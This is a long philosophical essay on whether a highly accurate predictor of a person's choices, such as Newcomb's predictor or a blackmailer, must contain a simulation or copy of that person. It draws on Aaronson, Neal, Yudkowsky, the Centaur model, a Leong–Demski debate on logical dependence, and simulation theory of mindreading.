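The comparison also shows that the argument assumes the predictor must be right under every rule a person might adopt for making the choice. The method works because one can write a new program for each question. The answer about a single program is just a yes or a no, which somebody could guess correctly. Likewise, a predictor needs to know about Andrew only if the person really does make the choice depend on Andrew. Without the assumption, the fact that people *could* use any of their memories doesn't show that the predictor must know all of them.

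Predicting one choice is therefore much easier than predicting every choice. Tossing a coin will predict a two-way choice correctly half the time, but will predict twenty in a row only about once in a million tries. If someone made twenty choices depend on twenty unrelated memories and the predictor got them all right, it would be hard to deny that it had access to those memories. The predictor in Aaronson's post, by contrast, has played hundreds of times with various people and never been wrong. Luck can't explain that, but a simple rule might, if the players all decided in ordinary ways, such as by asking themselves whether they trusted the predictor.

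Another reader doubted that people, with their limited mental powers, can make a choice depend on anything at all. Aaronson replied that the predictor needs only enough power to forecast the choice and any aspect of the person or their surroundings "to which that choice might be sensitive", and that it would then contain another instance of the person at least at the moment of choosing. This more careful claim makes the size of the copy depend on the person. The predictor may need a very full copy of someone who counts letters from childhood memories, but hardly any copy of someone who decided years ago to take one box and never thinks about it again.

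The reader who had raised the first objection later pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor's job would get much easier, because it would only have to check whether someone knew the argument and accepted it. People who decide for widely known reasons are easier to predict than people who decide on a whim, since a predictor can learn the reasons from a book.

### Trying to be unpredictable

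The person in Aaronson's story decides by counting letters in order to be hard to predict. Most people don't decide this way, and many who try to be unpredictable fail. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) describes a program Aaronson wrote that invited people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked, and tried to guess each press in advance. It only checked which key had more often followed the most recent short sequence of presses, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. Researchers who used brain scans to predict which of two buttons someone would press, four seconds or more ahead, were right about 60% of the time. The tasks aren't equivalent, because the researchers designed theirs so that earlier presses would reveal little about later ones. But the G and H program shows that a predictor can do fairly well without modelling any of a person's thoughts,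 even when that person is free to be as erratic as they like.

Aaronson doesn't think such results threaten free will, since salespeople and demagogues have always relied on people being somewhat predictable. He thinks 99% accuracy would be a different matter, and that nobody yet knows whether the laws of physics allow a machine to predict people that well.

Counting letters also works better than pressing keys on impulse, because the person doesn't know the total until they have counted. Neal mentions a similar method, which is to take one box if the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number. A predictor could look up the number and do the sum in advance, but it can't look up whether the person will think of using the phone number rather than the camp. Even with a great many facts about someone, it wouldn't know which one will come to mind. To know that, the predictor seems to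 need some way of following the person's thinking.

### Near-perfect accuracy

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reached much the same conclusion independently of Aaronson, having first written it up some twenty years earlier in a paper that the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. He grants that many actions are easy to predict. But any part of a person's memory can affect what they do, so he thinks accurately forecasting the harder choices requires a simulation that uses almost every detail of the person's memories and inclinations. He adds that anyone who wants others to take a near-perfect predictor seriously should at least hint at how it works without simulating the person or receiving information from the future.

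In his 2026 paper, Neal also gives a statistical reason. Sorting people into categories depends on having past cases to count, but if a predictor measured a brain down to the strength of individual synapses, the connections between nerve cells, no past case would match. To use such detail, the predictor would have to calculate what this brain was going to do from knowledge of how brains work. Neal thinks that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% requires this kind of simulation. The simulation would also have to include the person's surroundings, because the choice might depend on whether a pencil lead breaks while the person is doing a calculation.

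Suppose that a predictor is always right about most people and has a 50% chance of being right about each of the others. To be right 99.99% of the time overall, it can guess about at most one person in 5,000. Newcomb's problem has divided careful people for decades, and it seems very likely that more than one person in 5,000 is undecided enough for a stray memory to change their choice. A predictor this accurate must get nearly all of those people right, and cues that sort people into types won't be enough.

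But a copy might not be enough either. According to quantum physics, nobody can duplicate the exact state of a physical system without disturbing the original. It is an open question whether thinking depends on such fine detail. Neal guesses that it's possible in principle to create a conscious being quite similar to the person, but that in some cases this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Suppose that tiny differences in someone's brain or surroundings would lead them to take one box in 90% of cases and both in the other 10%. A predictor that ran a thousand slightly different copies and went with the majority would still be right only 90% of the time. A friend who knew only that this person nearly always takes one box would do equally well.

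Neal therefore makes a strong case for what near-perfect prediction of varied people would require, but doesn't show whether anyone could achieve it. The argument also rests partly on the lack of alternatives, so it would be weaker if someone described another method that was accurate enough.

### The most accurate model of a person

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, worries that an AI trying to predict the people around it might find that its most accurate model of a human being is a simulation, which could be detailed enough to be a person. He compares this with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the movements of the planets with combinations of circles that bore little resemblance to the real solar system. Later astronomers simulated the planets, calculating from moment to moment where a simplified version of each would be. Their predictions were so accurate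 that unexplained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led them to Neptune.

Part of his reason is that the model would have to predict everything people say, including what they say about their own experience. If someone used a very accurate model of Yudkowsky to predict his answer to "Are you conscious?", the model would produce that answer for much the same reasons he would.

Yudkowsky writes that the most precise model "may well be" a person, though not necessarily the same person as the original. This is weaker than Aaronson's conclusion that the predictor contains another *you*. Yudkowsky also considers the objection that a model could use summaries and probabilities instead of detailed thoughts, and so predict well without being conscious. He replies that this would be very convenient but that nobody knows it to be true, because the parts of a model that stand for summaries still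 interact and might add up to a mind. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that such a model would be conscious. Testing whether a model is a person is also a difficult problem.

His argument is about the *most* accurate model of everything a person does. The blackmailer only wants to know whether the victim will pay, and she can put up with mistakes. For more than a thousand years, the early astronomers used their circles to predict roughly where Mars would be, although the planets don't move that way. If people are like planets in this respect, a predictor might do quite well with a model that works nothing like a mind.

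A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised the further possibility that an AI could reason about what a model would do without running it. This would work for a model of a person only if one can know the result of a process without going through its steps.

### A program that returns 42

A predictor can clearly work out the result of some processes without simulating them. For example, a short computer program might set a number to zero and then run two nested loops, one with 1,000 rounds and the other with 999. In each of the 999,000 combined rounds, it divides the number, checks the remainder and changes the number in one of two ways. Working out the final value by hand would take months, but the program never uses that value. Its last line returns 42 whatever happened in the loops. A programmer can see this in a few seconds, after checking that the loops must end and that the program never divides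 by zero.

One reply is that the programmer has still run a model of the program. The loops don't affect the result, so the program is equivalent to the single instruction "return 42", which the programmer has run mentally. Similarly, a perfect predictor would have to include every part of the person that affects the choice. This seems right, but it is compatible with most of what a critic of the copy argument claims, because the part that affects the choice may be very small. If a man would refuse to pay any blackmailer under any circumstances, a model that always outputs "refuse" is enough to predict his response, and nobody would call that model a copy of him.

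Some programs have such shortcuts, but no general method finds one for every program. Aaronson mentions the relevant theorem in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. A single program can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input, in about n^2.0001 steps, but no program can simulate all of them in significantly fewer than n² steps.

Human choices probably vary in the same way. An observer can tell that a cannonball flying east will land east of the cannon without knowing its weight or speed. Predicting the exact spot takes much more information. Predicting whether someone will take one box or two, or pay or refuse, is like predicting east or west, and for many people the answer is easy to see. But if someone fires the cannon almost straight up, a light wind can determine which side the ball lands on, and even predicting east or west requires a detailed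 calculation. The same is true of predicting people who are nearly undecided or who count letters. How many people are in this position is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between decisions.

### Planning towards the same goal

A predictor can also identify someone's goal and then work out for itself how best to achieve it. Suppose the victim is running for mayor, the election is three weeks away, and the blackmailer knows that the victim wants above all to win. The blackmailer considers what a candidate in that position should do, concludes that $1,000 is a small price for three weeks of silence, and predicts that the victim will pay. She doesn't need to know the victim's memories or follow her train of thought, because two competent planners with the same goal will often reach the same decision by different steps.

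In chess, for example, people can predict a grandmaster's results or moves without copying the grandmaster's brain. Someone who barely knows the rules can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, even if they can't predict a single move. A strong player can often predict the moves too, by looking for the best move in each position.

This answers Neal's demand for another mechanism, but the method fails in several kinds of case. The predictor may be wrong about the goal. If the candidate cares more about never giving in to a bully than about winning the election, an excellent plan for winning leads to the wrong forecast. People also plan badly. A clever predictor might see that the candidate could make the secret less damaging by telling a friendly journalist first, and expect her to do so, when the idea never occurs to her. To avoid such errors, the predictor has to include the victim's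 limitations, and the more of them it includes, the closer it comes to a simulation.

Knowing what a person wants may not be enough to predict their choice. Two blackmail victims could both want to keep the secret and save their money, but one follows causal decision theory and pays, while the other follows functional decision theory and refuses. The predictor also has to know how each of them reasons.

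The time available also matters. If the victim must answer within a minute, the predictor may be able to recognise a familiar kind of situation and guess the usual response. If she has two weeks, she can consider legal advice, her spouse's likely reaction and many other things. The predictor then has the difficult planning task of working out which of these she will pursue. This method could be quite accurate for someone with clear aims and ordinary good sense, but it's hard to see how it could be right 9,999 times in 10,000 about people in general.

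### Centaur

It may also be possible to train a predictor on far more data than the gesture researchers had. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented such a system, Centaur, in *Nature*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model that Meta had trained on a vast amount of text, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of written records from 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Given a description of the task and what the participant has done so far, the model estimates how likely each possible next response is.

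Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose records they had left out of its training. It predicted their choices better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists design for particular kinds of task. It also still worked when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, which can make a simpler predictor fail. These results are impressive, but they are far from the near-perfect accuracy that Neal has in mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical analysis, grants that Centaur seems to predict some test participants' decisions effectively.

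Researchers disagree about what that success means. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people think across many kinds of tasks. They take its ability to reproduce human behaviour as a sign that it shares something with the mechanisms of human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* raises theoretical doubts about this inference. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a unified "model of behavior *sans* cognition". It argues that Centaur doesn't propose any mechanisms of cognition, and that a system of its kind could probably learn to predict any data with enough statistical regularity, including data not produced by humans.

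The critics are right that accurate predictions don't reveal Centaur's mechanism, but that mechanism could still be human-like. A model that learned from a great deal of human writing might have picked up some of the steps by which people reason, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out.

Centaur counts against the idea that good prediction requires a copy of the person. The same trained model predicts every participant, using only the record of that person's session so far. It may contain a general model of how people behave in experiments, but nobody gave it the participant's memories. Centaur also has an easier task than Aaronson's predictor. People in psychology experiments usually have no reason to outwit a forecaster, and they make many similar choices in a row. A blackmailer has to predict a single choice with much higher stakes, and normally has no record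 of how her victim responded to earlier threats.

### A blackmailer who is right three times in four

The copy argument hardly applies to the blackmailer who judges people by their trembling hands and is right about 75 in 100. She could reach that figure by predicting half of her targets perfectly and tossing a coin for the rest, without knowing anything about what the rest were thinking. The people she predicts perfectly might have an obvious motive, a known reputation or a very reliable nervous habit.

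Neal thinks that a modest success rate is evidence against a faithful simulation. He finds it hard to imagine a simulation that the person inside couldn't tell from real life but that was right only 70% of the time. His one exception is a highly accurate simulation followed by random mistakes, for example by a careless assistant who puts the money in the wrong boxes. In the blackmail case, an accomplice might muddle the list of people to threaten. Unless there are mistakes like these, 75% accuracy suggests that the blackmailer has no faithful copy of her victims. She may still have a crude one, since a bad simulation can easily be right 75% of the time.

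Blackmail victims also have different reasons from the person who tries to outwit the predictor at Camp Kirkville. A man who would refuse to pay wants to be predictable, because a blackmailer who foresees his refusal will leave him alone. A man who would otherwise pay might gain by letting a count of letters decide, so that he pays only half the time. If the blackmailer gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $1,000 when he refuses, threatening him earns her nothing on average. She can work this out without counting the letters, as long as she knows that he will leave the matter to chance. Aaronson makes a similar point about people who toss a coin in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor only has to know the probability of each choice.

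A much higher success rate wouldn't by itself prove that the blackmailer was simulating anyone, because if almost everyone would pay, she could do very well by always guessing that they will. Neal rules out such guessing by requiring equal accuracy for both choices. He gives 99.99% as an example, not as the point where a copy becomes necessary. There may be no such point, because a blackmailer could go from 75% to 80% either by finding a better cue or by building a more detailed model of her victims.

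## The view that anything that tracks a choice contains the chooser

Aaronson's predictor contained a copy of the person because it had to follow their thoughts through the camp, the counsellor and the candy bars. A more radical view holds that if a process reliably gives the same answer as a person, the person is in some sense inside it, even if it got the answer by a shortcut rather than by following their thoughts. On this view, a blackmailer with a good enough method of predicting her victims would have them inside that method, however little she knew about what they were thinking.

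Chris Leong and Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued about this view in a long exchange of comments on the forum LessWrong. The exchange began in April 2019, when Leong posted the question *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*. Anthropics is the study of how to reason about which of several indistinguishable individuals you are. Demski found the radical view appealing but was far from certain of it, and he said he was not speaking for his colleagues.

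### Logical dependence

Two pocket calculators in different cities both work out 7 × 8. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 56 on one display knows what the other shows. Their outputs must agree because of what they compute. This relation is called *logical dependence*. It is also commonly called subjunctive dependence, the name Leong uses in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) and takes from MIRI's paper on functional decision theory. Two decision processes are linked in this way when they involve the same calculation. Sometimes the link has an ordinary causal origin, as when one person does a sum, tells someone else the answer, and both act on it. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the choice are linked although neither causes the other.

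The gene that matches people's choices is different, because it doesn't calculate anything the person calculates. Functional decision theorists need to tell these cases apart, since their advice depends on what else computes the output of a person's decision procedure. They also have to say what the world would be like if the procedure had given a different output. This is called a logical counterfactual, and it is awkward to reason about because it resembles asking what would happen if 7 × 8 were 57.

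Leong thinks that these links depend largely on what a person knows. His earlier post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* describes two players who each choose A or B. Both get 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. A player who learns that the other will make the same choice should pick A, and so should a player who learns that the other will pick A. But only the first fact makes the other player's choice seem to vary with one's own. Leong later added that a predictor could truthfully tell each player a different one of these facts. Only one of them would then see a link between the two choices, although they are playing the same game.

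### A perfect predictor without a second mind

Demski answered Leong's question with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes are transparent. A person sees a very large pile of money, which is there only if they are the sort of person who would take most of it and leave the rest. With the pile in front of them, they find it hard to believe that they could lose anything by taking all of it. Demski suggested that they should doubt what they see, because they might be in the predictor's simulation.

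Leong would accept this view only as an analogy, because it relies on functionalism, which is controversial, and he wanted to keep questions about consciousness out of decision theory. He also thought a predictor might forecast someone perfectly from high-level properties, without a simulation detailed enough to be conscious. For example, a predictor could forecast how a man who refuses every blackmailer will respond to a threat just by knowing that he always refuses.

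Another objection was that a predictor needs only one simulation to forecast a million identical clones, so anyone in that situation is almost certainly a clone, not the simulation. Demski replied that a tiny chance of being the simulation is enough, and cited a theorem by Jessica Taylor. A rough calculation shows why. With the usual prizes, the chance of being the simulation is about one in a million, but the simulation's choice decides whether a million boxes each contain $1,000,000. If the person cares about what all the clones receive, this makes one-boxing worth about $1,000,000 on average, far more than the $1,000 it costs. Demski admitted that he found the result surprising.

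This answers the point about numbers, but it assumes that the person could be the simulation, which Leong denied for a predictor that reasons from high-level properties. Demski accepted the strange consequence. He said that, for purposes of decision theory, it is practical to treat every equally good means of predicting someone as equally an instance of that person, "and hence equally conscious". Both a physicist's simulation of the brain and a logician's argument about what the person will do would count.

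### Demski's reasons

Demski's main reason was simplicity. A decision theorist already needs a theory of which processes depend on a person's choice. If that theory also determines which processes the person might be, the theorist doesn't need a second one. He compared this with the discovery that part of logic has the same structure as the natural numbers. Someone could still insist that the numbers in logic are different from those in mathematics, but it would be harder to say how.

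Demski gave another example from the study of self-location. One robot assigns probabilities to being each of its copies, and another assigns the copies different degrees of concern. If the calculations come out the same, the two robots run equivalent code, and only the programmer's comments differ. Demski thought the notions of "a process that depends on me" and "a process I might be" could turn out to be related in the same way. If nobody could find a difference in how a mind used the two notions, he saw little reason to keep both.

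He also couldn't imagine what else would settle the question. Without the link to decision theory, it seemed to him, consciousness would be a property that a lump of matter could have or lack arbitrarily. A decision theory's recommendations shouldn't depend on whether a table is metal or wood, and he thought replacing carbon with silicon in a brain should matter just as little.

Leong used the name *naive functionalism* for the view that any process logically dependent on your choice counts as an instance of you. He called it naive because it leaves out the possibility that a high-level predictor isn't conscious, and Demski accepted the name. Leong objected that giving the same output as someone doesn't make a process mentally identical to them. Even a functionalist might think the complexity of the process matters, and Leong wasn't sure functionalism was true. He wanted a reason to think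 the view's strange consequences were less strange than they sounded, and the view's simplicity didn't give him one.

This objection seems right. The robots are a good example because they are assumed to run equivalent code. A detailed simulation of a man and the rule "he always refuses" may predict the same response to every threat, but they go through very different steps. Demski's argument works only if those steps don't matter, and the robot example doesn't show that, because the robots go through the same steps.

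During the exchange, Demski also said that he had been thinking mainly about which processes a person might *be*, and that he was unsure what to say about consciousness itself. That makes his position easier to defend, but it leaves the blackmailer's case open, because whether she frightens her models depends on whether they feel anything.

### A list of conscious beings

Leong wanted a theory of self-location that would accept any list of conscious beings as input. Suppose a blackmailer forecasts her victim's decision with a written chart, and the chart always matches his decision. Someone who hears the threat can be certain of being the victim if the list contains only him, but not if it also contains the chart. The theory would give the consequences of either list, and philosophers could argue separately about which list was correct. Leong called this the abstracting approach and Demski's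 the reductive approach, because Demski's includes an answer to that question by counting whatever depends on the choice.

Demski said that his answer needed nothing beyond the decision theory, whereas any other account of consciousness would add something to it. Leong thought the comparison was unfair because his own approach covers more cases. Anyone who assumes naive functionalism can put all the logically dependent processes on the list, and the two approaches then give the same results from the same assumptions. With any other theory of consciousness, only Leong's approach works.

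Demski replied by comparing their task to writing a software library, a collection of code that other programs can use. They are trying to write a decision theory library, but don't yet know what it should do or how its parts should fit together. Leong wants it to call a separate consciousness library, which programmers could replace if they changed their minds. Demski couldn't see where his code would call it. He suspected that consciousness was the wrong kind of component for the job, and preferred to write whatever the decision problems required. If the finished code happened to behave like naive functionalism, he would take that as a sign that its supporters might be partly right.

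Leong said that this made Demski's position much clearer. He accepted that an extra component might hold back research on logical counterfactuals, but still wanted theorists to keep consciousness separate where that was easy. The comparison is a reasonable defence of a way of working, since researchers who don't yet know what form a theory will take can't be sure which parts will be replaceable. But it is little help in deciding whether a chart is conscious, because a theorist might leave consciousness out to keep the theory simple even if the chart had it.

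### A box that always outputs "true"

Leong then looked for a process that depends on a person's choice but plainly isn't that person. Leong's example is a box that always outputs "true", whatever anyone does. Someone has to say "true" or "false", and a trustworthy predictor tells them that the box will give the same output as they do. They don't know what the box will output, so from their point of view its output varies with their choice.

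Leong thinks logical dependence depends on what the person knows, and Demski said he probably agreed. On that understanding, the box is linked to the person even though it calculates nothing, so the strong form of the view implies that it is an instance of them. The example would fail if logical dependence required the box to carry out the person's calculation. Leong added that the box needn't receive the same input as the person. A second person facing a quite different decision could be linked to the same box, which would then have two people's experiences at once.

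Demski responded with the weaker claim that anything linked to a person has that person somewhere in its computation, including its past. This doesn't require the box to be conscious. He compared the box to the transcript of a conversation. A speaker had to say a word for it to appear on the page, so the speaker is part of how the transcript came about, but nobody thinks the transcript is conscious.

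This is a large retreat. Earlier in the exchange, Leong had complained that Demski was switching between a weak and a strong sense of having someone "inside" a computation, and Demski had answered that the two might be the same. The two senses clearly differ in the case of the transcript.

Leong pointed out that even the weak claim seems false of the box. The person is in the predictor's past but not the box's, and the box would have output "true" even if the person had never been born.

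### A box chosen by a predictor

Demski asked how anyone could reliably get into this situation. If the box matches the person's choice by chance, and the predictor merely guesses that it will, the person has been lucky, and their belief in a link reflects an inaccurate view of the world. A predictor could reliably arrange a match by simulating the person and then choosing between a box that always outputs "true" and one that always outputs "false". In that case, it is the predictor's choice of box that varies with the person's choice, and the history of the predictor's decision includes a copy of the person.

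Leong thought this was a good point, so he made the story more complicated. In the new version, the person sees the code of a "Truth Tester" instead of the predictor's code. The Truth Tester has checked the predictor and found it accurate, so the person never learns what the predictor would have done if the box hadn't matched.

### The asteroid

Demski himself gave a harder version of this case. The Truth Tester has verified the predictor, and the person has verified the Truth Tester. The predictor then tells the person that the direction they are about to turn their head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a particular asteroid. The person doesn't know the orbit, so it now seems linked to their next movement. But the asteroid has been circling the Sun for billions of years, and no one's decision about which way to turn their head is part of its history.

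His first answer was that the predictor probably worked out the head movement and then looked for an asteroid to match, or picked an asteroid and then chose a rule for matching orbits to directions. This is plausible, because there are so many asteroids and possible rules that a predictor that knows the answer can always find a match. The person would then be part of the history of that search, as they were part of the history of the choice of box.

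However, the person already knows which asteroid the predictor has named. Given that knowledge, turning the other way would be evidence that this asteroid has a different orbit, even though the person may want to say that the predictor would then have named a different asteroid. Demski acknowledged this difficulty and realised that the chosen box had raised it too, since the person already knows which box is in front of them. He tried saying that the person only suspects that some rule connects movements with orbits, without knowing which movement goes with which orbit, but he wasn't sure what that meant. He ended by asking in what sense a thing must "vary with" a choice for its history to contain a copy of the chooser.

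The view needs an answer to that question. Demski told Leong that he was as willing to narrow the idea of dependence as to widen the set of things that count as a person. If it seemed absurd that someone was in the history of an asteroid's orbit, he could say that the orbit didn't really depend on them. Leong hadn't realised this, and said he would be very surprised if the two notions coincided, because they seemed to be different types of thing. Demski's flexibility protects the view from counterexamples, but it also undermines one of his arguments for it. He had praised simpler theories for making bolder predictions, and a theory doesn't predict much if its defenders can redefine dependence whenever a case looks bad.

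### Reasoning about a decision procedure

Nate Soares has a related but more careful view of what the predictor contains. In notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he distinguishes a person from their decision algorithm, the much smaller part of them that settles a simple choice. Soares thinks that if Omega reasons accurately about the algorithm's result, it instantiates the algorithm "in the relevant sense", even if it doesn't simulate the whole person. He imagines Omega's little sister, Omicron, who can't predict what picture a person would draw but can easily tell whether they will take one box. Omicron's forecast may contain the procedure that the person uses for Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't contain the person who feels the wind on their face.

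Soares illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the result. Later, someone else checks whether 1,331 is prime, and dividing by 7 is one step of that longer calculation. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet, although both calculations include that step. Soares regards himself as a longer calculation that contains his decision algorithm. When he takes one box, he credits the algorithm, not himself, with filling it.

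Like Aaronson, Soares thinks that how much of a person a predictor must contain depends on how that person decides. He says that someone who wavers over Newcomb's problem, swayed by their personality and the last argument they heard, puts much more of themselves into the choice than he does.

It is less clear that correct reasoning about a procedure always instantiates it. The programmer who saw that a program would return 42 never went through its loops. Soares could answer that the loops didn't determine the result, or that for decision theory it is enough that the two outputs agree for a good reason. Neither answer requires the programmer to have run a second copy of the loops. Soares also doesn't claim that Omicron's reasoning has experiences.

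Some of this disagreement is about words. Carlsmith identifies with his whole self, so if a squid-like creature ten light years away ran his decision algorithm, he would feel that he could control something else very far away. Soares would say that the shared algorithm governs them both. Carlsmith thought Soares's way of talking was coherent and expected that they would soon be debating only the wording. Another contributor to *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* identifies the person with the algorithm and concludes that it is meaningless to ask which version one is. Agreeing to use "you" in any of these ways wouldn't settle whether a model feels afraid.

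### Trembling hands

The blackmailer who relies on trembling hands is right about only three people in four. Demski also considered moderately accurate predictors like this. If someone can already work out the prediction, their choice tells them nothing new about it. If they can't, he argued, the predictor must have information about their choice that they lack, and so must be significantly connected to them. For example, it might have watched them make similar decisions.

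Neal's predictor is a difficult case for this argument. It may have no record of the participant's own decisions, only of how other people in the same category chose, yet the participant can still have good reason to expect its forecast to be right. Demski could find copies of the participant behind that forecast only by counting strangers who happen to think alike. He could instead say that the forecast and the choice are merely correlated, as a functional decision theorist would say about the gene.

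The weak claim fits the blackmailer better, because she has met her victim. When she steered the conversation towards his secret, he recognised the danger and his hands began to shake. He is therefore part of the history of her forecast, as a speaker is part of the history of a transcript. But the fear occurred in his mind before she predicted anything, and her rule, "restless hands, will pay", doesn't create a second instance of it. The weak claim would also hold if she had noticed only his wet umbrella in the hall, which would not help her predict whether he will pay.

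The trembling she sees may not come from the part of his mind that will make the decision, either. Nobody has asked him for money yet. If he is simply frightened, the fear may cause both the trembling now and the payment later. But the two aren't results of the same calculation, so there is no logical dependence between them, and even naive functionalism gives no reason to think that her forecast contains him. If he has wondered what he would do if she threatened him, and trembles because he realises that he would pay, then his decision procedure has already run in his own brain, and she has seen a sign of the result.

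A second mind would have to come from something else she does, such as imagining his fear and following it through to a decision.

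## Whether people predict one another by simulating minds

The blackmailer is human, so how she predicts a payment depends partly on how people predict one another in general. Psychologists use *mindreading* to mean the ordinary ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behaviour. For example, a person is mindreading when she sees a neighbour leave the house with an empty shopping bag and infers that he wants milk and believes the shop is open. Some philosophers and psychologists hold the "theory theory", that people do this by applying general knowledge about minds. Others think people use their own minds as models of other people's.

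### Rules about minds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a typical example of the generalisations theory theorists have in mind: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an act will bring it about, then other things being equal they will decide to do it. For example, a blackmailer knows that her victim wants a secret kept and that he believes paying will keep it, so she infers that he will pay.

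She needn't be able to state this rule, just as most people can't state the grammar of their own language. Theory theorists disagree about where such knowledge comes from. Some think children build it up as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them when they fail. Others think much of it is innate.

A rule that holds only "other things being equal" does not settle what the victim will do, because he also wants to keep his $1,000 and perhaps to avoid looking weak. To predict his decision from rules alone, the blackmailer needs to know how people weigh such wishes against one another, and that may take a great many rules.

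### Using one's own mind as the model

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed an alternative, which Alvin Goldman took up soon afterwards. The blackmailer already has something that weighs fear against money, namely her own ability to make decisions. On the simulation view, she puts it to a second use:

1. She forms an idea of what the victim believes and wants.
2. She imagines having those beliefs and desires herself.
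3. She lets her own decision-making work on them as if they were real.
4. It produces a pretend decision, such as "pay", which she doesn't act on.
5. She attributes that decision to the victim and predicts that he will pay.

When a blackmailer uses her own decision-making to predict what her victim will do, simulation theorists say it is running "off-line", because it is disconnected from action. They often compare this to testing an aircraft. An engineer can calculate from aerodynamics how a plane will behave, or put a model of it in a wind tunnel and watch. The blackmailer can use her own mind as the model, because it works much like her victim's.

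Goldman and Gordon disagree about how the predictor gets from the pretend decision to the prediction. Goldman thinks that she looks inward, recognises the state her own mind has produced, and attributes the same state to the victim. Gordon thinks that she imagines *being* the victim, much as an actor becomes a character, and needn't look inward. On Gordon's account, she finds out whether the victim expects his neighbours to hear the secret by imagining being him and asking whether the neighbours will hear it.

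Daniel Dennett objected that this might be the theory theory in disguise. If someone imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what they imagine depends on what they know about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are like one another in a way that they are not like bridges, so one person's mind can go through the same process as another's without either person knowing how the process works. This is a good answer about the third step but a less convincing one about the first, because the blackmailer still has to find out what her victim believes and wants, and she can't learn that from her own decision-making.

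The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols have been persistent critics of the view, but they accept one kind of simulation. In *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* they note that Stich could easily predict Nichols's answer to 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum himself. Here the predictor puts himself in the other person's actual situation. The blackmailer can't do that unless she is being blackmailed too. She would have to run her decision-making on beliefs and desires she doesn't have, and Stich and Nichols doubt that people predict decisions this way.

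### Dividing the work

Most theorists now think that people use both knowledge and simulation to predict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2017 revision, calls this the consensus but adds that the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Some hybrid accounts hold that people rely mainly on knowledge and use simulation to fill in the gaps, while others hold the reverse.

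In Heal's version, whether people simulate one another depends on what they are trying to predict. She thinks they simulate one another's *reasoning*. If a man wants sushi and believes he can order it by phone, anyone can work out what he will do by thinking it through from his position. But if he has taken an unfamiliar drug, the predictor needs to know what the drug does, and thinking it through won't help, because the drug doesn't affect him by giving him reasons.

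Her distinction gives a blackmailer a reason to combine the two methods. The victim's hands shake without his reasoning that they should, so the blackmailer has to know that frightened people tremble. To predict how he will weigh exposure against $1,000, she could go through the reasoning herself. If he panics instead of reasoning, she would need knowledge to predict his response too.

Simulation theorists also point out that people often wrongly assume that others know what they know and want what they want. The blackmailer made this mistake when she expected everybody to pay because she herself dreaded the newspapers. She may have simulated other people's decisions without setting aside her own wishes. But she might equally have relied on a false generalisation, that everyone dreads the newspapers as she does. Since the error fits both accounts, a better test would need a mistake that only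 one of them predicts.

### The price of a lottery ticket

Stich and Nichols thought they had found a way to test whether people predict one another by simulation or from knowledge. If people use their own decision-making to predict others, their predictions should reproduce its quirks, including ones they have never heard of, whereas if they rely on knowledge, they should miss any quirk that isn't part of that knowledge.

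The quirk they chose came from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. A few days before the Super Bowl, she sold $1 tickets for a football pool in the office of an insurance agency. Some people could choose their ticket and others had to take the one she offered. The day before the game, she asked how much they would sell it back for. Those who had chosen their tickets asked for more than four times as much, although choosing a ticket doesn't make it more likely to win.

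Stich and Nichols read a description of the experiment to a group of undergraduates, who predicted no significant difference between the two prices. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris replied that the students had the wrong inputs, and that even a good simulator who starts from the wrong beliefs and desires will get the wrong answer. Langer's participants had each experienced only one of the two conditions and had owned their tickets for days, whereas the students heard about both conditions and made their predictions a minute or two later. Stich and Nichols agreed that this was a fair objection.

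Nichols, Stich and two colleagues then designed a better test, which they reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They first repeated Langer's experiment without the long delay. Thirty people received a ticket for a $30 lottery, and half of them chose theirs from three. After they had spent about five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical, the experimenter asked how much they would want for selling the ticket back. Next, the researchers filmed a confederate going through the same procedure, once with a choice of ticket and once without. They showed one version to 38 observers and the other to 39, and asked them to predict the price he would name.

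| Average price | Chose the ticket | Had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's office workers | $8.67 | $1.96 |
| Participants in the repeat | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Observers' predictions | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| Predictions, leaving out those above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

The observers came from the same population as the participants, so they probably had the same quirk. They watched the man make his decision, and all those the researchers interviewed afterwards remembered whether he had chosen his ticket. Yet the predictions didn't differ significantly in either pair. Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers had relied on everyday knowledge about people, which doesn't include the effect of choosing a ticket.

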